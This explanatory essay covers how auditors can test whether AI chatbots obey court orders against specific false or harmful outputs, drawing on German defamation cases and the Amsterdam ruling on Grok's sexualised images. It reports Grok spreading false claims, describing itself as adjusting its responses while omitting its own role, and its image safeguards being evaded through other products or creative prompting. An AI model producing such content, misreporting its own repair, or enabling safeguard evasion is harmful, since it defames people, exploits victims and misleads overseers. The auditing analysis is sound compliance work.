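# How an auditor could verify that an AI model obeys an order to stop saying something

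## What has to be checked, and what an auditor can see

Courts and regulators have begun to order AI companies to stop their models from producing a particular claim, text or kind of image. The auditor is whoever checks that the company obeys the order, whether that is a court's expert, a regulator, the person who brought the claim, or an independent tester. An auditor can check a website by opening the page and looking for the offending sentence. A chatbot writes each answer anew, its wording varies, and people can phrase their questions in endless ways, so a few answers without the banned content don't prove that the company has obeyed.

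In an invented case, Clara Venn is an architect who once testified as a witness in a fraud trial. A company's chatbot falsely tells people that she was convicted of fraud, and a court orders the company to stop this. The prohibited statement is the claim the order forbids, including any rewordings the order covers. A single answer containing it is a violation. A week later, the company reports that it has fixed the fault. Venn's lawyer then asks the chatbot "Who is Clara Venn?" ten times. The first nine answers are harmless paragraphs about her buildings, but the tenth repeats the claim that she was convicted of fraud.

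### Why the tenth answer differs

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, roughly 3.5 English characters for the model Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product, where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer:

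Pr(answer | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × Pr(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose an answer has reached "Clara Venn is an architect who in 2019 was". The model gives "awarded" a probability of 0.6, "called" (as a witness) 0.3 and "convicted" 0.1. Nine times in ten, the draw misses "convicted" and the answer stays clean. When "convicted" is drawn, "of fraud" becomes by far the most likely continuation, and the rest of the false sentence follows almost automatically. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect: after one unlikely sensitive token, the probabilities for the next ones concentrate on the sensitive content. A single draw can therefore decide the whole answer. The probability that ten draws in a row all miss a one-in-ten word is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the lawyer could easily have seen ten clean answers and wrongly concluded that the model was obeying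 the order.

How often unlikely words come up depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the probability of "convicted" stays at 10 percent. At 0.5 it falls to about 2 percent, and at 2 it rises to about 19. Near zero the model picks the most probable word every time, which is called greedy decoding. A tester who used greedy decoding would never see "convicted" here, although ordinary users see it in one answer out of ten. Reisizadeh and colleagues raise this objection to the standard tests of whether a model has forgotten something, nearly all of which use greedy decoding.

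Even greedy decoding does not completely fix a model's answer. Anthropic warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and that this can alter results. An auditor may also find no temperature setting to adjust. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. These limits matter little for checking an order, because the order covers the product as people use it, including its randomness.

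### Where the company can intervene

The company could have made its repair in any of several places, and answers that leave out the banned statement would look much the same from outside in each case. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) divides the techniques by aim into removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, and suppression, which keeps particular content out of its answers.

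An output filter is pure suppression. It is a separate check, such as a word list or a second model, that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training from which the model computes its probabilities, so the model still generates the sentence about Venn as often as before. Filters can miss the claim or block answers that don't make it. One that looks for "convicted" lets "served time for defrauding clients" through and may block "Venn was never convicted". To recognise the claim, the filter has to contain some version of it.

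Standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are text that the company places before every conversation, such as "Do not state that Clara Venn has a criminal record". They again leave the weights unchanged, but they change the text from which the model computes its next word. The probability of "convicted" may therefore drop from 0.1 to 0.001, but it need not reach zero. Bogen and colleagues call such methods generally imprecise. Another company's app may run on the same model with different standing instructions that lack the line about Venn.

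Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to the question and passes both to the model. If a gossip site reports that Venn was convicted, the company can block the site. Anthropic, for example, has let administrators set allowed or blocked domains for its web-page fetching tool since October 2026. Blocking a site changes which documents the model receives, but not the model's weights or the rest of the web. If another site copies the story, violations return even though the company has changed nothing.

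Knowledge editing is a small change to the model's weights meant to alter one fact, here the link between Venn and a conviction, while leaving the rest of the model and all of the training data unchanged. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression too, because they make content less likely without guaranteeing its absence. They also warn of collateral damage, which here could mean that the model loses information about Venn's buildings or the fact that she testified. Experiments are needed to determine how deep either kind of change goes.

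Full retraining means deleting the documents in question and training a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard because the deleted documents cannot have shaped the new weights, and they use a model trained this way as the reference model for judging unlearning. Retraining today's large models is often prohibitively expensive, and it does not guarantee clean answers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can produce a phone number that appears nowhere in its training data, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. In Venn's case, perhaps no document ever stated that she was convicted, and the model pieced the claim together from accurate reports of the trial. The company would then have no false document to delete. It would have to remove true reporting, and the new model might make the same bad guess from what remained.

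### An order about statements is not an order to erase

Venn's order concerns what the chatbot tells people. The company complies if the answers stop containing the claim, so a good filter may be enough. A demand for erasure concerns the information the company holds, which a filter doesn't remove. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives individuals a right to demand erasure, but Bogen and colleagues note that how far this right reaches into trained models is still disputed. Retraining may satisfy such a demand even if the chatbot keeps making the false claim. The two duties can also conflict, because the filter that protects Venn has to store the same information that an erasure request would delete.

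An auditor checks an order about statements by counting violations in the model's answers. To check an erasure order, the auditor needs the training records and perhaps the weights, because answers without violations are only weak evidence of erasure.

### What the auditor must settle before the test

The parties to an audit have to agree in advance which statements count as violations, what range of questions the test is meant to represent, who grades the answers, and how many violations are too many. If they leave these open until they see the results, each will argue for the choices that favor it.

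If the order forbids saying that Clara Venn was convicted of fraud, "Clara Venn was found guilty of defrauding clients" plainly violates it. "She served eighteen months after the trial" implies a conviction without using the word. "She was charged with fraud" is a different falsehood, and whether the order covers it depends on the order's wording. A translation of a text that the user pasted in may contain the words but arguably doesn't make the claim. Nazeri and colleagues define harmful output as a set of texts that an answer cannot leave once it has entered, whatever follows. This definition suits instructions for a scam but fits defamation badly, because "Venn was convicted of fraud, according to a website whose report a court has found to be false" starts as a violation and ends as something close to a correction. The auditor should therefore grade whole answers, and grade them together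 with the question, because a bare "Yes" to "Was Clara Venn convicted of fraud?" is a clear violation.

The violation rate is the share of answers that are violations. It is defined only for a given question population, which is a set of questions and how often each is asked. If question q makes up a share w(q) of all questions and has violation probability p(q), the rate is the weighted average Σ w(q) · p(q). Suppose 70 percent of people who ask about Venn want to know about her buildings and never get a violation, 28 percent ask who she is and get one in 10 percent of answers, and 2 percent ask what she was convicted of and get one in 50 percent of answers. The rate is then 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 3.8 percent. A tester who asks only about her conviction would measure 50 percent on the same chatbot.

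Red-team sampling, which uses questions chosen because they are likely to bring out the prohibited statement, finds violations quickly but doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter them. Lists of single questions also differ from real conversations, where part of the request often appears only in earlier turns, as *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) documents. For example, "So was she convicted?" makes no sense without those turns. A measured violation rate also applies only to the version of the product that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the obstacles for outside evaluators that providers update models during a test, or switch to weaker ones under heavy load without notice.

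The grader is the person or program that decides whether an answer is a violation. Word lists are easy to use but crude. Word-overlap scores, one of several methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues describe, would treat "Venn was not convicted of fraud" as nearly identical to the prohibited statement. An entailment test checks whether a person who read the answer would normally infer the statement from it, which is much closer to what matters to Venn. An auditor can also have a second AI model judge each answer, or pay people to read them. Any grader's mistakes will affect the measured violation rate. If a grader wrongly flags one clean answer in a hundred, a chatbot that obeys perfectly will appear to have a violation rate of 1 percent.

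The auditor also needs a tolerated rate of violations. Read literally, Venn's order allows none, and no amount of questioning can confirm that the chatbot never violates it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a system seen only from outside, unless the auditor adds further assumptions. A test can give an upper confidence bound, which is the highest violation rate still plausible from the results at a chosen confidence level. The bound falls as the number of sampled answers grows, and someone has to decide how low it must be. Even at one violation per 10,000 answers, a chatbot that gives 200,000 answers about Venn in a month would call her a convicted fraudster about twenty times.

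An average can also hide very bad results on one question, so the parties may want a separate limit for the most obvious questions. They need a rule, too, for answers that someone obtained only through elaborate trickery. Bogen and colleagues expect privacy law, at least, to apply a test of reasonable effort, which would depend on how hard it is to extract the suppressed information.

### Three levels of access

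Anyone can question a model from outside, which auditors call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the product that the order covers, because a developer's connection to the same model may lack the public chatbot's filter and standing instructions. A single violation shows that the product still makes the prohibited statement. Clean answers are weaker evidence, and the auditor cannot tell from them what prevented the statement, since Casper and colleagues note that an outsider cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Some services give a hint about the cause. For example, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers that a declined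 request comes back marked as a refusal, with a category.

If the company also discloses word probabilities, the auditor can see the 0.1 probability of "convicted" without waiting for the model to produce the word. If the company refuses, asking more questions may partly make up for the loss. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that auditors can sometimes compensate for limited access with more queries and computing power. But they studied measuring fairness and detecting manipulation and lies, and access was decisive for detecting manipulation, so we don't know how much querying or computing power could replace access when checking an order like Venn's.

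Logs of real conversations record what people ask about Venn, how often, after which earlier turns, and what answers they got. An outside tester can only guess at these things, so the logs are the natural source for the question population. But they omit questions nobody has asked yet, and the company holds them and may select which ones to hand over. Logs also expire. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, and a log kept only that long is gone when an auditor arrives in the third month, unless the court has ordered the company to preserve it.

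Privacy also limits the use of logs. Unusual wording can identify a writer even after the names are blacked out, so *The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends strict access control and keeping as little data as possible. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) offers a partial solution, a detector for other kinds of harmful content that runs only on the AI's answers. In Venn's case, such a detector would catch "she was convicted of fraud" but miss the bare "Yes".

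An auditor with access to the weights, or white-box access, can run the model without its filter or standing instructions, inspect its internal activity while it processes Venn's name, and train it further to see whether the claim comes back. Only this level of access lets an auditor tell directly whether the repair is in the model itself or in the filter and instructions around it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the input and output classifiers in its deepest level of access, which would let an auditor test a filter by itself. The company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model, because auditors can work through a controlled connection or on its premises. Casper and colleagues argue that internal inspection can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which questioning the model from outside cannot, though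 they concede that the methods are imperfect.

The weights don't show what people read. A system can still comply fully when the bare model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.1, provided a good filter removes the claim before users see it. And even if the weights hold no trace of the claim, the model can repeat it from a web page it retrieves.

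## German orders against single false statements by Grok and Google

Two German courts have issued orders much like the one in Clara Venn's invented case. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg banned a false statement that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had made about an association. In May 2026 a court in Munich banned false statements about two publishers in the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. Both orders are preliminary injunctions, which a court can grant quickly to stop a harm before a full trial. In German legal abbreviations, an LG is a regional court, an OLG is the higher regional court above it, and the BGH is the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases.

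### Campact v. xAI

Campact is an association that runs political campaigns and is funded by private donations. On 6 August 2025, Grok's public account on X answered a user with a list of five German institutions that supposedly depended on state funding. According to the list, a high share of Campact's income came from federal money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the law firm's overview of the case, notes that Campact learned of the claim because the exchange was public. If the user had asked in a private chat, Campact would probably never have known.

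On 23 September LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop making or spreading the claim. The order reprints the entire post and underlines the parts it forbids. The court's reasons deal only with the claim that Campact receives state or federal money. The order names the user who prompted the post but does not quote the user's question, so an auditor who wants to ask it again has to look it up in the annex or on X.

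xAI had an opportunity to respond before the court decided and filed nothing, and the post was still online on the day of the order. Because the claim could damage Campact's reputation, it was up to xAI to show that it was true. The court also rejected the idea that readers discount a claim because an AI wrote it, since Grok describes its own answers as based on facts. By presenting the answers on its account, xAI had made them its own. For each violation the company faces a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. A second entry, Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, gives the status of the case as unknown and mentions neither an appeal nor a fine.

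### What one question to Grok can show

*LG Hamburg*, an article by the German technology news site heise, describes a check made soon after the order. Heise asked Grok whether Campact was funded by taxes. Grok correctly answered that it was not and added that misinformation about this was circulating, but left out that Grok had spread some of it. When heise asked about the injunction, Grok confirmed it and added a sentence about respecting the law and adjusting its responses.

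One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has been fixed. If Grok still made the claim in half of its answers to the question about taxes, heise would have had an even chance of getting a correct answer.

Heise's question also differed from the situation in which the violation had occurred. It named Campact and asked for a yes or no, whereas in August the claim had been one line in a list of five institutions. A model may answer the direct question correctly and still include Campact the next time someone asks which organisations live on state money. Press reports about the injunction were also online by then, and Grok may have drawn on them. Repeatedly asking for such lists in public threads on X would have been a closer test of what the court had banned.

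Grok's sentence about adjusting its responses is not evidence of a repair, because a language model can produce that sentence whether or not the company has changed anything.

### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

The case that LG München I (2026) decided on 28 May began on 20 January 2026, when someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the company's name. The AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages, opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also named one of the publisher's subsidiaries.

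The same search produced a different text on 26 January. The new text added the claim that the publisher sent bills after phone calls that had never taken place. It left out the claims that the publisher kept changing its name, withheld digital content that customers had paid for and ignored letters. The court found the subsidiary's name only in the first version, so the subsidiary's right to an order rested on that version alone. An auditor who had searched only on 26 January could have missed the problem that affected the subsidiary six days earlier. When an order covers several claims about several parties, the auditor therefore needs a separate violation rate for each claim and each party.

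The overview's central false claim linked the publishers to other, dubious companies. None of the web pages the overview cited made that connection. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. Google could not have solved the problem by blocking a defamatory page, because nobody had published the claim. The court relied on this when it held that the overviews were Google's own statements, and that Google could not claim the legal protection of a company that merely lists or hosts what others write.

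The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers then used. On 10 February the search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the search was producing other texts, with an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

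Google argued that there was no danger of repetition, because machine learning had revised the text and nobody could call up the old version any more. The court accepted that the overviews varied and that the old ones were not currently appearing. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements returned, and by its own account it could not rule out that its algorithms would display them again. The judges therefore refused to treat a run of answers without the statements as proof of a repair, for much the same reason that Venn's lawyer should not trust nine harmless paragraphs.

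The order forbids eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, including accusations of running scams, having ties to the dubious companies, and luring customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge. Each list ends by referring to the overviews as they appeared, which the judgment reproduces. Google objected that the order was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court replied that the reproduced overviews defined the banned statements well enough without the query. An auditor should therefore test other searches too, such as the company's name with "reviews" or "cancel subscription". The court also refused to limit the order to Germany.

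Google said it did not know whether the overviews had ever appeared. The publishers produced emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a complete first page of results, and the court found this sufficient. Because this was a preliminary proceeding, the publishers only had to make their facts credible, not fully prove them. An auditor documenting a violation for a full trial should also record the exact query, time, place and account settings.

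The maximum fine is again €250,000 per violation, with detention of the company's managers as the alternative. In June a Google spokesperson called the errors "specific and narrow" and announced an appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) also described the ruling as not yet final.

### A clinic's chatbot and its keyword filter

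Two weeks before the Munich judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a smaller company, Aesthetify, which offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its website had a chatbot to answer questions and book appointments. On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about the qualifications of the two doctors who run the company. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then specialists in aesthetic medicine, and finally specialists in aesthetic treatments. The doctors hold no specialist title, and the last two titles don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the court banned all three claims.

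Unlike xAI and Google, Aesthetify reacted at once. It switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist. It also added a filter to remove that word from the answers. The court accepted that the chatbot had since stopped making such statements, but issued the order anyway because Aesthetify had refused to sign an undertaking backed by a penalty. The quick repair also counted against the company, because it showed how much control Aesthetify had over the chatbot's answers.

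Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the error because its chatbot worked only from website texts and other company material that contained nothing false. The judges did not think foreseeability mattered for the order, but they added that the error was foreseeable anyway. They reasoned that people considering cosmetic procedures want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful operator would have anticipated both the question and a made-up answer, and prevented that answer before the launch. The court left open whether an operator is also responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with loaded questions. This suggests that an auditor could put the plain, obvious questions first and report red-team sampling separately.

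The filter would also be worth testing. It may miss "board-certified plastic surgeon" in an English answer, and it may suppress true statements, because some of the clinic's other doctors had specialist titles. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the BGH because the legal questions were new.

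### How far an order reaches beyond its words

A model rarely repeats a false claim in the same words, so an order against one wording alone would be nearly useless. German courts address this with the same-core rule (Kerntheorie), under which an injunction also covers conduct that differs from the banned conduct in its details but is the same in essence. In OLG Bamberg's *Anforderungen an die sekundäre Darlegungs- und Beweislast der Schuldnerin im Zwangsvollstreckungsverfahren* (2026), a company was under an order to stop letting customers conclude contracts through a particular website, and the court held that the order also covered violations with the same core on the company's other websites. By the same reasoning, the Hamburg order would probably cover the claim about Campact in Grok's app, although its text refers to the account on X. A court might decide differently, though, because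 a chatbot is very different from a website for concluding contracts.

The BGH (2018) refused to extend the rule in cases about true statements that invade someone's privacy. An order against such a statement doesn't cover one that contains other, lesser information and intrudes less. A claimant also can't use the rule to enforce rights that were not part of the original case. So the Hamburg order protects only Campact, and if Grok makes a false statement about the funding of another association on the August list, that association has to go to court itself. The Munich judgment has a separate list for each publisher for the same reason.

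EU law also prohibits member states from making companies that host other people's writing monitor everything they store. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an Austrian court's order to Facebook went too far under this rule. The order required Facebook to stop spreading the allegations in a user's defamatory comment about an Austrian politician, both word for word and in words with an equivalent meaning.

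The Court of Justice allowed orders against equivalent content, because otherwise people could evade an order by changing a few words, and the victim would have to sue again each time. To be covered, the equivalent content must convey essentially the same message and contain elements the order specifies, such as the name of the person concerned. Its wording must also be close enough to the original that the host can rely on automated search tools without making an independent assessment. An order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

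These conditions protect hosts, and LG München I held that Google was not acting as a host when its AI wrote the overviews. An order against an AI company may therefore cover rewordings that take some judgment to recognise. This is unsettled, because neither the Munich nor the Hamburg court had to rule on a later, reworded answer. The conditions are still useful for drafting orders, because two graders are much more likely to agree on what violates an order if it names the person, the accusation and the circumstances.

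### Grading answers about Clara Venn

Suppose the court has forbidden the company "to claim or spread the claim that Clara Venn was convicted of fraud". The table grades eight possible answers based on the German decisions. These are proposed grades, which an auditor would settle with both parties before the test, and a court could decide the borderline ones differently.

| Type of answer | Sample answer | Grade |
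|---|---|---|
| Identical | "Clara Venn was convicted of fraud." | Violation |
| Reworded | "A jury found the architect Clara Venn guilty of swindling investors." | Violation |
| Implied, with only one natural reading | "Venn went back to designing houses once she had served her sentence for the investment scam." | Violation |
| Implied, with other possible readings | "Venn's name came up in a fraud trial, so clients may want to be careful." | No violation |
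| Hedged | "There are indications that Venn was convicted of fraud, but I can't confirm this." | Borderline |
| Quoted in order to deny it | "The claim that Venn was convicted of fraud is false. She was a witness." | No violation |
| Attributed to a source | "According to a gossip site, Venn was convicted of fraud." | Violation |
| A lesser accusation | "Venn was charged with fraud but never convicted." | No violation |

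A court can ban an implied claim only if it is a factual claim and readers cannot avoid drawing it. The Munich publishers failed to get a ban on the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this sentence, and LG München I regarded it as at most a conclusion that readers might draw. The two implied answers differ on this test. The answer that Venn "served her sentence" leaves no room for an innocent explanation. The warning to clients is unpleasant for her, but a reader could equally take her for a victim or a witness.

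Whether a hedged answer violates an order depends on how the order is drafted. The Munich ban for the parent company included the claim that there were "indications" of scams, because one of the overviews had used that phrase, so an answer that repeats this hedge about the parent company clearly violates it. Venn's order has no such wording. Her lawyer can argue that a hedge does little to protect her reputation and leaves the core claim the same, while the company can reply that a suspicion contains less information than a conviction. It is better to ask the court at the start for wording that covers hedged claims. Without it, the auditor can report the rate both ways. If 6 of 200 answers are clear violations and another 4 are hedged, the rate is 3 percent without the hedged answers and 5 percent with them.

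Venn would want people to read an answer that repeats the claim in order to deny it. Google's later overviews, which distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, were no longer part of the Munich dispute. If a grader that only matched words counted such corrections as violations, the measured violation rate would rise as the chatbot improved.

Attributing a claim to a source is a weak defence when the order also forbids spreading the claim. Google argued that its overviews linked to their sources and that users could check them. The court answered that a statement's author is normally still liable even if readers could disprove it with further research, particularly when the summary is understandable by itself and does not warn that it may be unreliable. An auditor should grade an answer that attributes the claim to a gossip site differently if it goes on to reject the site's report.

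The claim in the last row that Venn was charged is a different falsehood, and the same sentence denies that Venn was convicted. Venn may well have grounds for a second order against it. The BGH's privacy decision is only a loose analogy because it concerned true statements, but it suggests caution about extending an order to accusations with less content. The auditor should list such answers separately, so that a repair that changes "convicted" to "charged" isn't counted as a success.

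### When a bad answer leads to a fine

Under Section 890 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which treats these fines much like criminal penalties, a court can fine a company for violating an order only if the company itself was at fault, through intent or negligence. The original order requires no fault, so LG München I could ban Google's statements without considering whether Google had been careless. A court would have to establish fault before fining Google for a later violation.

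Courts usually look at whether the company took adequate precautions. According to the lawyer Damm's summary of a 2015 decision, OLG Frankfurt held that a court can fine a company that has not taken all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent violations by its employees and agents. In *Ordnungsgeld wegen "Anstiftung" des Konzertpublikums zum Gesang* (2024), a case about singing by a concert audience, OLG München held that a person under an order can be fined even for the acts of third parties, if those acts are attributable to that person and the person is at fault. A chatbot is a more direct case, because the Hamm judges treated Aesthetify's chatbot as a technical tool of the company rather than a third party. On that view, fault would lie in how the company configured, tested and supervised the chatbot.

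Reasonable measures can include removing statements that are already public. The BGH (2018) held that an order to refrain from something can also require a person to act, depending on how the court interprets the order, although it found no violation in that case. In LG München I's *Ordnungsgeld wegen Zuwiderhandlung gegen Unterlassungsurteil* (2025), a publisher had to pay €1,500 because an online article was still accessible after the publisher received the judgment. An auditor of the Hamburg order should therefore start by checking whether the link to Grok's post of 6 August still opens.

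German procedure helps Venn's lawyer, who cannot see what precautions the company took. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Verstoß gegen Unterlassungstitel bei* (2022), if the banned conduct appears from the outside to be continuing, the company has to explain how it now operates and, where relevant, what it has done to comply. A single violation therefore helps a claimant far more than a single clean answer helps the company, because a dated record of the tenth answer could force the company to describe its filter, its instructions and its tests.

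One answer that repeats the banned claim is enough to start enforcement, and can be enough for a fine if the company did nothing or has no convincing explanation. Suppose the company added a line to the chatbot's standing instructions, asked it "Who is Clara Venn?" ten times, and stopped testing when none of the answers contained the claim. A chatbot that still makes the claim in one answer out of ten can easily pass that test, so a court could well find the company negligent. The company would be in a stronger position if it had tested hundreds of answers to varied questions, installed a filter that recognises rewordings of the claim, and fixed the remaining failure within hours of learning about it.

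A stricter view, which the Munich judgment partly supports, is that the company chose a product whose answers vary at random, knows after the order exactly which claim to prevent, and could stop the chatbot from answering any question about Venn. LG München I remarked that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, so Google would struggle to argue that switching them off for searches about two publishers is unreasonable. But a complete block would also remove correct information, including the correction that Venn was only a witness. It would also be harder to build for a general chatbot, which can bring her up in answers to questions that don't mention her. None of the three German judgments sets a tolerated violation rate or specifies how much testing is reasonable.

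The number of violations does not directly determine the size of the fine. The €250,000 is a maximum, far above the €1,500 in the case of the article. Under the BGH's *Ordnungsmittelverfahren wegen Verstoßes gegen einen Unterlassungstitel* (2020), a court can combine repeated violations into a single one if they form a natural unit, whereas the Dutch order against Grok's undressing images uses daily penalties. If one unrepaired fault made the chatbot call Venn a convicted fraudster twenty times in a month, a German court might impose one fine for all twenty. The violation rate would still matter, because a high rate is strong evidence that the company's precautions were inadequate.

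## The Amsterdam order against Grok's undressing images

In March 2026, a judge in Amsterdam had to weigh one party's test of a chatbot against the other's, which the German courts had not had to do. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wanted Grok to stop producing sexual images of children and sexual images that undress real people without their consent. It sued xAI, the American company X Corp., and the Irish company that runs the platform X in Europe. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the companies said they shared both aims. The main dispute was whether their safeguards worked.

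### From the January measures to the March test

Around 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures on the platform, and sexualised images soon flooded the site. The companies say that on 4 January xAI strengthened its filters against sexual images of children. Around 9 January the companies restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and by 20 January xAI had tightened its safeguards worldwide.

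Offlimits demanded on 4 February that the companies stop, received no reply, and applied to the court on 19 February. The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. The judge later dated this denial to 9 March, the day the two sides met.

At the meeting, Offlimits said its tests had still produced such images, but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and obtained a sexualised video made from a photograph of a real person. On 11 March it sent the companies examples and wrote that both free and paid accounts could still generate such material. At the hearing the next day, the companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok-in-X, the chatbot built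 into the platform, had refused them.

An auditor should also record how many attempts failed before one succeeded. The lawyers did not ask for this number and the judgment does not contain it, so the video shows that Grok could still produce the content but does not establish a violation rate. Offlimits didn't need a rate, because the companies had denied that such images were possible at all, and one example refutes that denial. If xAI had claimed that fewer than one in 10,000 such requests succeeded, a single video could not have refuted it.

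### Why the replay did not convince the judge

The judge held, with only a brief explanation, that the refusals did not remove the doubts about the safeguards. The companies had not tested prompts that mention the ages of minors, yet they insisted that no prompt could produce sexual images of children. They had also reported refusals only from Grok-in-X, and the judge had already asked why the safeguards seemed not to cover the standalone app.

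A few refusals could be due to chance. The companies had also seen the prompts before they repeated them. A company can block a known wording by adding it to an input filter, which checks the user's request before the model processes it, but close variants will still get through. Nothing in the judgment indicates that xAI did this, but repeating the same prompts cannot show whether the problem was fixed or only those wordings were blocked. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes gaps in the January safeguards, which stopped some of the more obvious requests but not creative prompting.

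A more convincing replay would have used the same product and type of account that Offlimits used, and repeated each prompt many times. It would also have included new prompts of the same kind that xAI had never seen.

### Content that testers may not generate

The companies said they had not tested prompts with minors' ages because such prompts are illegal. That is a good reason not to run the test, but without it they had no evidence for their claim that Grok could not generate such images. They had also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100 percent compliance, which the judge found inconsistent with that claim. They could have defended a narrower position by describing the filters, listing the lawful tests Grok had passed, and admitting that they did not know the violation rate for the most serious category.

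Outside testers face the same barrier, and the company may take them to court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the theory that the company is responsible. In Amsterdam, the companies also argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images, whoever else may be liable.

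An auditor can partly work around the legal barrier by checking for safeguards instead of trying to generate banned images. Offlimits wrote that Grok did not check whether the person in a picture was an adult, and lawful requests may be enough to find out whether such a check exists. An auditor with separate access to the input filter could see which requests it blocks without generating any images, although even writing those requests may need legal clearance. The auditor could also sample images that users have already made, within the legal limits on handling them.

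Grading the images is also difficult. Offlimits submitted images of a fictional person whom it described as a minor. The judge did not decide the images' legal status, because nobody can establish a fictional person's age with certainty, but still counted them as a reason for doubt, since users could evidently test the limits of what was allowed.

### One chatbot, several products

In the letter of 6 March, "Grok" meant Grok-in-X, the chatbot on grok.com, and the @grok account on X. The letter did not list the standalone iPhone and Android apps, and the companies' defence did not mention them either. If xAI had not extended the January measures to the apps, a perfect result on the platform would have been no evidence of how the apps behaved.

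Journalists and researchers had been finding such differences for weeks. In the New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the @grok account largely ignored requests for bikini pictures after X's announcement, but that the restrictions did not cover the app or the website. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,000 user conversations on 19 January by the nonprofit AI Forensics. Most involved nudity or sexual activity, and users could avoid the restrictions by going to the website or to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image a day later, it refused and replied that xAI had blocked such content.

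After X announced its curbs, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They tried a series of prompts in the middle and at the end of January, some of which stated that the person had not consented. Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized images, but the chatbot still complied, according to the agency's text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

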